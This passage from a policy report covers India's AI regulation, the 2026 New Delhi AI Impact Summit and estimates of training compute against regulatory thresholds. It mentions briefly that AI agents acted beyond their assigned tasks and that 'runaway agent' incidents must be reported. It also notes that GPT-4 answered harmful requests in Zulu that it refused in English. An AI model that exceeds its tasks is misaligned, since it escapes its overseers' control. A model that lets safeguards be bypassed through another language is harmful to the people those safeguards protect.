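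India also relies heavily on private companies, many of them foreign, that have their own views on how much it should build. At the Global Technology Summit in New Delhi in December 2026, Kishore Balaji of IBM said that a fully sovereign stack "may not be possible or even necessary", according to Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate*. Ashish Arora, who runs the data-centre company Nxtra by Airtel, expected much of India's new capacity to serve customers abroad, which would require openness to foreign technology. Both men's companies sell services that a more self-sufficient India might buy less of, but they have a point about cost, because duplicating every layer of the stack would leave less money for clinics and schools, where the 2018 strategy began.

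So India practises a thin form of developmentalism. It shares South Korea's purpose and support for learning, but it has an open market and imposes few conditions. This matters for safety rules because a state with a closed market could shield its own firms from foreign competition while it regulated them. India has left itself fewer ways to help its firms, and cheap computing and light regulation are two of the main ones.

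### Access as a principle

India made its clearest statement about restriction at the United Nations. In September 2025, Sibi George, a senior official in India's foreign ministry, spoke for India at a Security Council debate that South Korea convened on AI and international peace. He warned against stigmatising technologies, then said, "Access to technologies for developmental uses must not be restricted" (George, 2025, *UNSC Open Debate on 'Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security'*).

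In the context of the full speech, the sentence is hard to read as a rejection of all control, though it could be read that way on its own. George accepted that AI brings risks as well as benefits, supported collective efforts to regulate its military use, and noted that India had voted for a General Assembly resolution on the subject. He objected to limits on who may obtain a technology, which for AI means chip licences and restricted models. He did not object to testing or reporting by the companies that build the largest systems.

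The phrase "for developmental uses" is hard to apply. A GPU that helps forecast the monsoon can also help design a missile, and a model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief. Exporters usually can't see what a buyer will do, so a supplier that took George's principle seriously would need inspections or some other way to tell the uses apart, and George didn't offer one.

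According to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), external affairs minister S. Jaishankar recalled at the December 2026 summit that India had long had to find ways around strict export controls, when powerful states wanted to confine technology. He said the debate was now about spreading technology, and that spreading AI would be India's main focus. ETV Bharat's *India Must Leverage Its Diversity, Talent And Scale In Global Tech Race* (2026) reproduces remarks in which he warned that leaders may be tempted to turn their lead into outcomes and called the spread of technology "a leveller". Yet he also worried about the wrong people getting hold of it and cited the use of AI by the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, an example that supports the case for access controls.

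Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer at Anthropic, one of the incumbents, responded at the same conference. He said that India must have a place in the debate, but also that democracies should stay at the frontier, "even if that sometimes means export controls". India is a democracy but is not at the frontier, so his remark leaves open whether such controls would apply to it. That was a practical concern after the loss of model access in June 2026.

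### From "no reason" to pause to a promised law

For several years the government said it had no plans for an AI law. Vaishnaw's ministry told parliament in 2023 that it was not considering a law to regulate AI's growth, and Krishnan said in December 2025 that the government planned no dedicated AI law, according to Hindustan Times.

The change came gradually in 2026. In April the ministry set up two of the bodies that the guidelines had proposed, one to coordinate policy between ministries and the other to give technical advice (Mint, 2026). The committee had wanted to call the coordinating body the AI Governance Group, but the ministry named it the AI Governance and Economic Group, which suggests that economic goals were a priority. Even so, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new group would push for a single legal framework covering AI companies,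 including those that develop large language models. By early July Krishnan himself thought that India might need dedicated legislation as risks evolved, according to *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026).

In September 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly warned of catastrophe, and AI agents had been acting beyond their assigned tasks. On 21 September, a reporter asked IT ministry sources whether India would slow down. They replied, "We are not at the frontier end of it," and saw no reason to pause any research. They added that India had never necessarily intended to build frontier models and wanted applications and models that work for its own people (Business Standard, *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications*, 2026).

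The refusal was narrower than the headline suggests. The officials attributed the problem to frontier models and declined to stop Indian work on far less capable systems, but they did not argue that OpenAI or Anthropic should continue. They also said that companies already had to report incidents involving runaway agents as cyber incidents, and that the ministry was tightening the deadlines and content requirements for those reports.

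On 23 October Vaishnaw went much further, telling a conference in Delhi that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" at which India should have a law. By threshold he meant a level of danger, and he did not mention an amount of compute. He said that some would let a technology develop before regulating it, while Europe tends to suppress each innovation early, and that India's bias had always been towards innovation. But he said the race now had to be "moderated by safety of human beings".

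Vaishnaw named the nuclear industry as a template because countries had agreed on principles for it. That is a surprising choice for an Indian minister, since India has always refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty on the ground that it discriminates between countries that had the bomb early and everyone else. He had also pointed out a weakness in the comparison in September, when he said that nuclear safety is much easier to imagine than AI safety because nuclear technology is physical.

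His picture of the negotiations may explain the appeal. He said the top three or four AI ecosystems, "countries like us", would sit together and settle the principles by which to judge AI (NDTV, 2026). A month earlier, sources in his ministry had placed India away from the frontier. Both descriptions can be true, because an ecosystem includes engineers, users and data centres as well as the best models, and Udayshankar cites a Stanford index that ranks India third. India could use its distance from the frontier to ask to be left out of a pause, and its place in the top four to ask for a role in writing the terms.

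### The paper that hadn't appeared

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month, as the first step towards the new law. *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) lists its planned themes as safety, a human-first approach, skills, inclusion and limits on harm. In late November officials told NDTV that the paper was still being vetted internally and would go to other ministries before its public release. It had apparently not appeared by early December.

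Accounts of its contents come from unnamed officials and don't quite agree. NDTV's sources described four strands: support for AI development, fixes to existing laws, a framework for liability, and standards for testing. They expected drafting of a law to begin only after the consultation. NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* reported instead that a draft law was in its final stages and that the public would have perhaps 60 days to comment. It also reported that the government was considering legislating in the Budget Session of parliament, which usually opens around the end of January. If the paper were published in mid-December with a 60-day comment period, only the later part of that session would be left for a bill.

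None of these accounts mentions a compute threshold or a licence to train models. NDTV Profit's sources said the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models. If those include a test that a model must pass before launch, as the headline states, they would in effect require a licence to sell, even if the statute didn't call it that. Such a rule would probably affect American and Chinese developers first, since the ministry says Indian firms are not building models that powerful.

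Vaishnaw also wants people to have "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control", but he has not explained who would do the stopping. A bank could switch off an agent that was making bad payments, and an Indian law could easily require it to have the means. No Indian regulator could halt a training run in California; it could at most block the finished model from the Indian market. If the developer has published the model's parameters, copies will keep running on computers that no ministry can find. "Stopping" could therefore mean a routine safety feature or something close to a power to impose a pause, and the paper will have to specify which one the minister meant.

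Other agencies have acted while the law is pending. On 30 October the telecoms regulator proposed draft guidelines that would hold operators responsible for failures of the AI in their networks, including AI they buy from others. A few days later CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, issued 107 pages of guidelines for auditing AI systems. According to Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI*, they sort systems into four tiers of criticality using eight factors, such as how severe a failure could be and how sensitive the data is. Under the guidelines, companies should report AI security breaches within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

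Six hours is a quarter of the shortest deadline in California's law. But the audit guidelines legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's approved list, and people in the industry told Mint they doubted that non-binding text would change much. The tiers still suggest how Indian officials might identify dangerous systems without counting FLOP. They would look at where a system is used and what it could damage. This approach would cover a small model running a power station but may miss a very capable one that nobody has deployed yet.

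### The Indian case for stronger rules

Some people in India want tougher AI regulation without wanting to slow frontier development. N. S. Nappinai, a Supreme Court lawyer who founded the online-safety group Cyber Saathi, told NDTV that India's approach to technology regulation had been cautious and, as a result, much delayed. She wants a robust law soon. She accepts the government's reliance on its rules for online intermediaries as a stopgap, but thinks a law should cover anyone who uses AI. Her proposals include labelling AI-generated content, defining specific crimes and improving privacy protection. She also wants the law to enable businesses, so it would be hard to call her an opponent of "AI for all".

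Others see an opportunity for influence. *The door is open*, a September 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety, both to benefit Indians and to set an example for other emerging economies. On this view, a serious safety law would serve the third aim of India's policy, because working rules and a competent testing body would give the government something to offer in negotiations.

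Kazim Rizvi, who directs the think tank The Dialogue, told NDTV that India is right to take its time over a standalone AI law while sector regulators deal with the risks they observe. He gave the example of the securities regulator, which now requires investment advisers to tell clients how far they rely on AI. The adviser stays responsible for the advice. In Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, an official made the related argument that if the central ministry "gets tight, it affects everyone", while a financial regulator can be strict with banks alone.

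Rizvi's approach looks reasonable for most everyday harms, and it lets a small start-up with a harmless product get on with its work. It is much weaker against the dangers that led California and the EU to write rules for the largest models. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a pathogen doesn't fall under banking, telecoms or securities, so each regulator could fairly assume that another was responsible. Nappinai's proposals wouldn't fully solve this either, since criminal penalties come after the harm. The separate requirements for powerful models that NDTV Profit reported would address it, provided the government also gives some institute the staff and computing power to run the tests.

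## What did the 2026 AI Impact Summit agree, and what did it leave out?

The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026, was the biggest test of India's bid for a say in global AI rules. It was the fourth international AI summit in the series and the first in the Global South. Ninety countries, including the United States, China and Russia, eventually endorsed its declaration. They agreed on many points about spreading AI but did not agree on anything about catastrophic risk.

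### From safety to impact

The series of AI summits began in November 2023, when Britain hosted 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley Park for the AI Safety Summit. Governments and companies there agreed that states should test new models before release, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026).

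The Seoul summit of May 2024 came closest to restricting capability. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. Ten countries and the EU also signed a leaders' declaration. India did not sign it, but joined a separate ministers' statement.

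France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and broadened the agenda to sustainability and inclusion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement. Britain complained that it was unclear on global governance and weak on national security, while US Vice President J.D. Vance criticised European regulation and wanted to talk about opportunities. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June 2025, the United States removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

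Singh and colleagues count 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in the Paris statement and none in New Delhi's. The Bletchley figure seems to include every "safe" and "safety", since the exact phrase occurs only four times in the body of the text. Word counts are a crude measure, but the New Delhi Declaration doesn't contain the words "safe", "safety", "risk" or "harm" at all.

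### Seven chakras

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) follows seven pillars, or "chakras": human capital, access for social empowerment, trustworthy AI, energy efficiency, science, democratising AI resources, and economic growth and social good. The pillars fall under three broad themes, or "sutras": people, planet and progress.

The pillar on AI resources matters most to latecomers. The signatories recognise the importance of making these resources cheaper and easier to get, so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI", which covers building AI as well as using it. But they do not promise chips, money or access to models. They "take note" of a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which in diplomatic usage means that they acknowledge it without necessarily supporting it. Singh and colleagues report that only 25 countries and organisations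 endorsed the charter.

The signatories agree in the preamble to seek a shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty", and the charter is subject to national laws. This wording suits a latecomer that wants no foreign limits on its laboratories, but it suits the United States equally well because US export controls on chips are national laws.

India had set up a working group on "Safe and Trusted AI", which proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository to help countries in the Global South test AI systems. The declaration headed its pillar on trust "Secure and Trusted AI" and renamed the repository the Trusted AI Commons, dropping "safe" and "safety" from the names. The signatories recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

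Most of the other pillars come with a platform or a set of principles. The Global AI Impact Commons, for example, collects accounts of AI projects that have worked, including the money, staff and technology each one needed. One entry covers Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms. African countries that share India's common-law tradition are now piloting it. A justice ministry could learn from such an entry, but it would still have to find the money for its own project.

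The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the short declaration. The wording was also nearly final before the New Delhi summit began. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that EU officials circulated on 10 February, differs from the published version in little except grammar. What ministers and researchers said at the summit therefore had almost no effect on the declaration.

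### Compared with Bletchley

Comparing the New Delhi text with *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) shows where they agree and differ.

| Subject | Bletchley Park, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" could come from the most capable models | No mention |
| Misuse and loss of control | Both are concerns, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology | "Potential security aspects" need more study |
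| Testing | Frontier developers bear a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing | No duty to test; a voluntary platform offers tools and benchmarks |
| Role of governments | Risk-based policies, public expertise and a research network on frontier safety | Policy frameworks that enable innovation and promote the public interest |
| Compute or capability thresholds | None | None |
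| Access | Help for developing countries to build AI capacity | Cheaper and wider access to AI resources for all countries |

The countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including India, set no compute threshold, cap or pause. They endorsed "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation and accepted that national approaches would differ. India has not withdrawn from the declaration. The New Delhi summit did not free latecomers from any rule, because the earlier declaration had never imposed one on them.

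The 2026 declaration dropped the agreed description of the danger and the expectation that frontier developers should deal with it. Latecomers have their own reasons to want both. Kenya, which endorsed both declarations, has few people who could check whether an American model would help someone make a pathogen, so it depends on the developer or a foreign institute to do so. The Trusted AI Commons may help a small regulator test a chatbot's reliability, but tests for biological misuse need specialists and often secret material.

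The declaration also contains little about latecomers' grievances. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and that the declaration sidesteps this concentration. The text contains nothing about chip licences or what happens when a supplier withdraws a model. It does not even use the phrase "developing countries", which appears in the Bletchley text.

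### Eighty-six, 91 or 92

Press reports give different totals for the endorsers, partly because the list kept growing and partly because it mixes countries with organisations. On 21 February Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91. Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls all 91 endorsers nations in its headline, although only 89 were countries.

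Colombia appears to have joined last. The foreign ministry's list now has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries and two organisations. Singh and colleagues at one point give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly a quarter of them did not endorse its declaration. Nigeria and Türkiye, both members of the Bletchley group, are missing from the New Delhi list, as are South Africa, Argentina and Pakistan. A government may fail to sign for procedural reasons, such as slow clearance at home, but the absence of Nigeria and South Africa still makes the declaration less representative of the Global South.

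### What the companies promised

On 19 February, Vaishnaw also announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary promises by AI companies. Singh and colleagues count thirteen signatories. The Asia Group, a consultancy, names eleven, none of them Chinese: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Canada's Cohere, and India's Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket.

One promise is that companies will study how people use AI and publish anonymised, aggregated results to help governments and researchers understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. An Indian official could use good data to see whether people use chatbots mainly to write software in Bengaluru or also to get farming advice in Bihar. However, the companies hold the raw records, so outsiders would find it hard to check the results they choose to publish.

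The other promise concerns tests in neglected languages and cultural settings. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*, companies and governments will work together on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for such tests, with "flexibility" over tools and methods. The tests may have some safety value, although the companies present them as a matter of quality and access. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got GPT-4 to answer harmful requests in Zulu that it refused in English. A company that tested only how well its model helps a Zulu-speaking student would miss that problem.

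Neither promise requires companies to provide evidence about dangerous capabilities, which was the point of the Seoul commitments. The new promises don't replace those commitments, so a company that signed both sets should still have its own thresholds for severe risk. DT Next reported that Vaishnaw called the new promises part of "a Global South-led perspective on AI governance". That description fits the testing promise fairly well, but it fits the usage data promise less well because a labour ministry in Washington or Berlin would be just as interested in the data.

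### Money and Pax Silica

At the summit, Reliance Industries also pledged $110 billion over seven years for AI and data infrastructure, and Adani Group pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power. Nolan reports that Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and deep technology within two years, while NewsX (2026) reports that he claimed more than $250 billion for infrastructure alone.

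These totals include spending planned over several years and money committed before the summit. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would together invest only a little over $50 billion in the first two years. Microsoft had already committed its $17.5 billion for India in 2025. Data centres in India give the country more control over its data and could make computing cheaper for local laboratories, but they will still run on imported chips.

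India made its most direct attempt to secure advanced chips on 20 February, when it joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that aims to build supply chains for AI and semiconductors that depend less on China. Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel were already members. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that India had not signed when the group began in December 2025, and that its founding declaration is more about AI than semiconductors. India's position had been much weaker in January 2025, when a US rule placed it in a second tier of countries whose access to advanced chips would depend on licences. Washington rescinded the rule that May.

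Pax Silica offers "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, and had no licensing requirement as of March 2026. Bhandari thinks American diplomats should assure buyers that Washington won't arbitrarily withdraw what it sells, and he expects India to hedge against depending on the United States. The reason for his caution is that a government that grants access on the basis of trust can later decide that a partner has lost it. He also thinks India has to do more to be considered a trusted partner.

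Roy (2026) reports in *India joins U.S. 'Pax Silica' semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions* that just before the deal, Donald Trump agreed to cut tariffs on Indian goods from 25% to 18%. He also dropped a further 25% levy after Prime Minister Narendra Modi agreed to stop buying Russian oil.

In a joint statement accompanying India's entry, the US and India rejected a "paralysis of fear" over AI and pledged to align their regulatory systems, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. That pledge could become awkward for India, because by the autumn its officials were considering tests that powerful models must pass before launch, and most of those models would be American.

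That week India endorsed the declaration, in which 90 countries agreed that access was important, and also negotiated access for itself through Pax Silica with the country that controls most of the supply. Bangladesh and Ethiopia endorsed the declaration too, but got nothing comparable from India's agreement.

### Did India push safety aside?

Critics of the summit can point out that India chose the theme, ran the working groups and presented a declaration that left out the central subject of the Bletchley summit. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", yet none of it reached the official outcome. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about losing control of AI, called it a good sign that there were any commitments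 at all and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

Defenders of the summit reply that the shift away from safety began earlier and that India was not solely responsible for it. The chronology supports them. References to safety had already fallen by more than half between the Seoul and Paris summits, and Britain and the United States had renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi summit was a natural progression from Paris, where the emphasis had started to move from governance to commerce.

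The United States welcomed the result. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), who heads the White House science office, approved of the summits' shift from safety to action and then to impact, though he suspected the change was mostly cosmetic. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said. The United States might well have declined to sign a declaration with Bletchley's language on catastrophic harm, as it had declined to sign the Paris statement.

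American pressure is a plausible reason the word "safe" was dropped, though no public draft shows who asked for the change. India had no obvious objection to the word, since its own working group had used it and the government had announced an AI Safety Institute. The United States, however, had recently removed "Safety" from the name of its own institute. American pressure wouldn't explain the whole agenda, because India had wanted the summit to be about development from the beginning, and the policy behind "AI for all" is older than the Trump administration's objections.

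Britain's behaviour is harder to explain. It rejected the Paris statement for being weak on governance and national security, then endorsed a New Delhi text with even less on governance and only a vague reference to security. Perhaps the British government wanted to support its host, or to stay close to Washington on both occasions.

Kratsios also made the latecomers' argument. He said that focusing AI policy on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents, and isolates developing countries" from full participation in the AI economy. This is an odd argument from the US government, since most of the incumbents are based in the United States. He then offered countries financing, technical volunteers and American technology for sale, and warned them against isolating themselves while trying to rebuild every layer of AI from scratch.

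The American sales pitch resembles the one List attacked, since Britain was also selling its goods and hadn't asked anyone to slow down. By that comparison, the American advice to adopt foreign technology now looks at least as much like kicking away the ladder as a safety rule does. Kratsios did promise to fit partner countries' own AI companies into American exports, which is more than List's British ministers offered. He could also be right that safety rules hurt latecomers, but American support for that argument is weak evidence because he has an interest in making it.

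Wider participation is the strongest point in defence of the summit. Bletchley was a closed meeting, while New Delhi admitted hundreds of thousands of visitors, and more than three times as many countries endorsed its declaration. *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), from Brookings, an American think tank that took part, reports that Krishnan, of the IT ministry, called the openness a deliberate attempt to democratise the summit. Brookings thought the new agenda reflected a widespread wish to benefit from AI and a fear that economic barriers, regulation or poorly suited systems would exclude people.

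Singh and colleagues go further, arguing that the summit established development as a legitimate basis for AI cooperation in its own right, whereas earlier meetings had treated it as something to address after safety. They also want governance that does not "entrench the existing concentration of technological capability". Carnegie India helped one of the working groups and contributed to the Global AI Impact Commons, so its scholars are judging an event they were involved in. Their point about who sets the agenda is still fair, because a country that will use AI in its clinics has as much reason to attend as one that builds it.

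But broad agreement is easier to get when a text requires little of its signatories. This one uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its ninety signatures show that many governments like the idea of access, but not that they would reject a testing duty or a threshold, since nobody asked them. Attendance had limits too. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) reported that attendees found the summit open to far more people than before, but thought fewer of the top officials and executives who make policy had come. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a participant who found Chinese participation "almost nonexistent" because the dates overlapped with Chinese New Year.

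The concerns of safety researchers and latecomers also overlap more than the argument over the summit's title suggests. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who led the International AI Safety Report and presented it in New Delhi, told Nolan that countries without a trustworthy supplier should prepare a "Plan B", and that no country should be able to use technology to dominate the others. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral and sells an alternative to American models, wanted every government and hospital to have access to AI's on-off switch. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, saw "real hunger" for open-source and sovereign AI away from the official photo opportunities. Nolan quotes no African or Latin American delegate, so her account doesn't show whether governments there regretted or welcomed the loss of the safety language.

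India displaced safety in the sense that it removed the subject when drafting the declaration. As host, it could have fought to keep at least a sentence on severe risks, though it would probably have lost the American endorsement. Given how little the declaration obliges anyone to do, keeping that sentence might have been worth losing a few signatures.

### Since February

India announced at the summit that it would expand its computing capacity to 100,000 graphics chips by the end of 2026. If that target covers the same chips as Udayshankar's late-November count of the shared pool, India was less than halfway there with a month left.

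MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* reports that nearly three dozen countries have signed a new declaration on AI regulatory policy under Pax Silica, a supply-chain group led by the largest incumbent. If Pax Silica develops this regulatory work further, it could have more influence over latecomers' safety rules than the New Delhi Declaration does.

The repositories will need regular upkeep. Singh and colleagues warn that the Global AI Impact Commons needs permanent staff and stable funding to check new entries and update old ones. They also want it to include failures, such as systems that harmed users or that an agency quietly dropped. Governments rarely publicise such failures, yet a poor country about to spend its only AI budget on a crop-advice service would learn more from them than from another success.

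Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. One of the Carnegie India essays suggests that the Swiss start talks on an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, that would independently audit AI models for all countries. Testing is expensive, and mostly large companies and a few state institutes can do it. A shared laboratory would give a country such as Kenya somewhere to send its questions about a model, if the established AI companies agreed to give the auditors access.

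## Do compute thresholds bind latecomers?

The EU has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and California and South Korea have thresholds of 10^26. Neither summit declaration set one. A threshold binds a latecomer only if one of its models exceeds it and the resulting duties take money or time that the developer can't easily spare. India's largest published model is far below both levels, but an Indian start-up's next model, planned for early 2027, could exceed the EU's threshold.

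### India's largest published model

The estimate C ≈ 6 × N × D, applied earlier to South Korea's public training data, comes from counting operations. When a model processes a token, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

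Many recent models are mixture-of-experts models. They contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, N counts only the parameters that process a given token, called active parameters.

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, released a 105-billion-parameter model of this type in early 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) describes it and a smaller sibling as India's largest models trained from scratch. On the model card, Sarvam AI gives 10.3 billion active parameters, with each token passing through eight of 128 experts. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* adds that the company trained it on 12 trillion tokens, entirely in India, on computers from the IndiaAI Mission. So

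C ≈ 6 × (1.03 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about 7% of the EU's threshold and 0.7% of the Californian and Korean one.

The estimate leaves out the stages after pre-training, such as reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards good answers. Those stages would have had to use more than twelve times as much compute as pre-training to bring the total to 10^25, which is very unlikely. Even if all 105 billion parameters are counted as active, the estimate rises only to 7.6 × 10^24. If Sarvam offers the model in Europe, it has at most the lighter duties that apply to general-purpose models below the threshold.

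### What India's public chips could train

On paper, India's public chips could train a much larger model. Nvidia's H100, a standard training chip since 2023, performs about 10^15 operations a second. Large training runs usually achieve 30 to 50% of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data from one another. At 40%, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the Mission's 38,000 subsidised chips were all as fast as an H100 and worked together, they would reach the EU's threshold in

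10^25 ÷ (38,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 660,000 seconds

or about 8 days. They would reach 10^26 in about 76 days.

Both times are best cases, because no developer could use the pool this way. Kumari reports in *Why India needs to keep its AI push going amid global calls* that the government has enlisted 15 computing providers. Chips in one training run must exchange data constantly, which works well inside one data centre but badly between providers in different cities. Some of the pool's chips are also slower than an H100. Hundreds of users share the pool, and the government would have to turn them all away for eight days.

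Actual allocations give a better idea of what Indian developers can train. By July 2026, according to Kumari, the government had approved 237 projects and allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours. On the same assumptions about the chips,

9.3 million × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The Mission had thus allocated slightly more compute across all its projects than the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A single developer would have needed three quarters of that total to reach the threshold, and more than seven times the total to reach 10^26. Divided evenly, that total would give each project about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a tenth of what Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model used.

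The allocation is also small for a pool of this size, since 38,000 chips running continuously would deliver 9.3 million hours in about ten days. Much of the pool may have been idle or come online late, or the official figure may leave out some of the use.

### A trillion parameters

In July 2026 Sarvam announced a model with more than a trillion parameters. Financial Express' *Sarvam plans trillion-parameter AI model in 6 months* reported that it would train on 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The expected cost of $150-200 million covers data, compute and research, according to Mint's *Sarvam’s trillion-parameter model to cost $150-200 million, says co-founder Pratyush Kumar*. In October Kumar expected to release the model in February. That looks optimistic, because the company was still setting up the cluster and he said training usually takes three to four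 months after that.

Neither report gives the number of active parameters or training tokens, so any estimate of training compute depends on assumptions about both. One comparison is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek's paper, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), lists 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and The Decoder reports that the model was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

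| Assumption for Sarvam's new model | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active parameters and tokens as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 billion | 33 trillion | 6 × 10^24 |
| Share of active parameters and tokens as in Sarvam's 105B model | 98 billion | 12 trillion | 7 × 10^24 |
| Share as in Sarvam's 105B model, tokens as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98 billion | 33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^25 |

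The hardware allows for more compute. A Blackwell chip does perhaps 9 × 10^14 useful operations a second at 16-bit precision, so 10,000 of them could perform about 9 × 10^25 in four months. Training with 8-bit numbers might double that and take the total past 10^26, though only if Sarvam used every chip for a single run with few interruptions. The model could therefore fall on either side of the EU's threshold but will probably stay below California's.

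Whether the EU's duties then apply depends on how Sarvam releases the model. It published the 105-billion-parameter model on Hugging Face, where anyone in Europe can download it, and EU law treats a public download as placing a model on the market. A latecomer can keep its model out of Europe by selling access only to Indian customers, but not easily if it publishes the parameters.

### Who has crossed the lines

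By mid-2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. Seven came from companies based outside the United States: two each from France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, and one each from ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. None came from India or South Korea.

Mistral is the clearest case of a threshold applying to a latecomer, because it is behind the frontier and its home market is the EU. More surprisingly, Aramco, an oil company in a latecomer country, reached 10^25 FLOP before any of India's AI developers did, because it has the money for a very large training run.

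Only two of the 33 models appeared to be above 10^26. Epoch estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and, much less confidently, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. American laboratories have almost certainly trained more models above that level since then.

Some of the models listed just above 10^25 may be below it. When developers publish too little, Epoch estimates compute from a model's test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch checked it. Epoch also named 22 models that it thought were below 10^25, though it couldn't rule out that they were above it. Outsiders mostly have to rely on such estimates, but a regulator can demand the developer's records.

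### How many models will follow

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, assigned 30 to 40% of it to training released models, and divided that among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median totals, with 90% intervals in brackets.

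| Models released by the end of | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Its scenarios for 2027 ranged from about 10 models (conservative) to about 80 (aggressive). Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, which misses many smaller ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. They also count models worldwide, including Chinese models that their developers may never offer in Europe or California.

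Neither forecast gives a breakdown by country. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale and name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as newcomers that had already done so. Newcomers don't always last, though, and Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff in 2024.

Kumar and Manning also expect about 15 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their medians imply about 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028 alone, so more than half of the models newly covered that year would use less than a tenth as much compute as the largest. Some would be incumbents' smaller models, but others would probably come from developers well behind the frontier.

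### What compliance would cost

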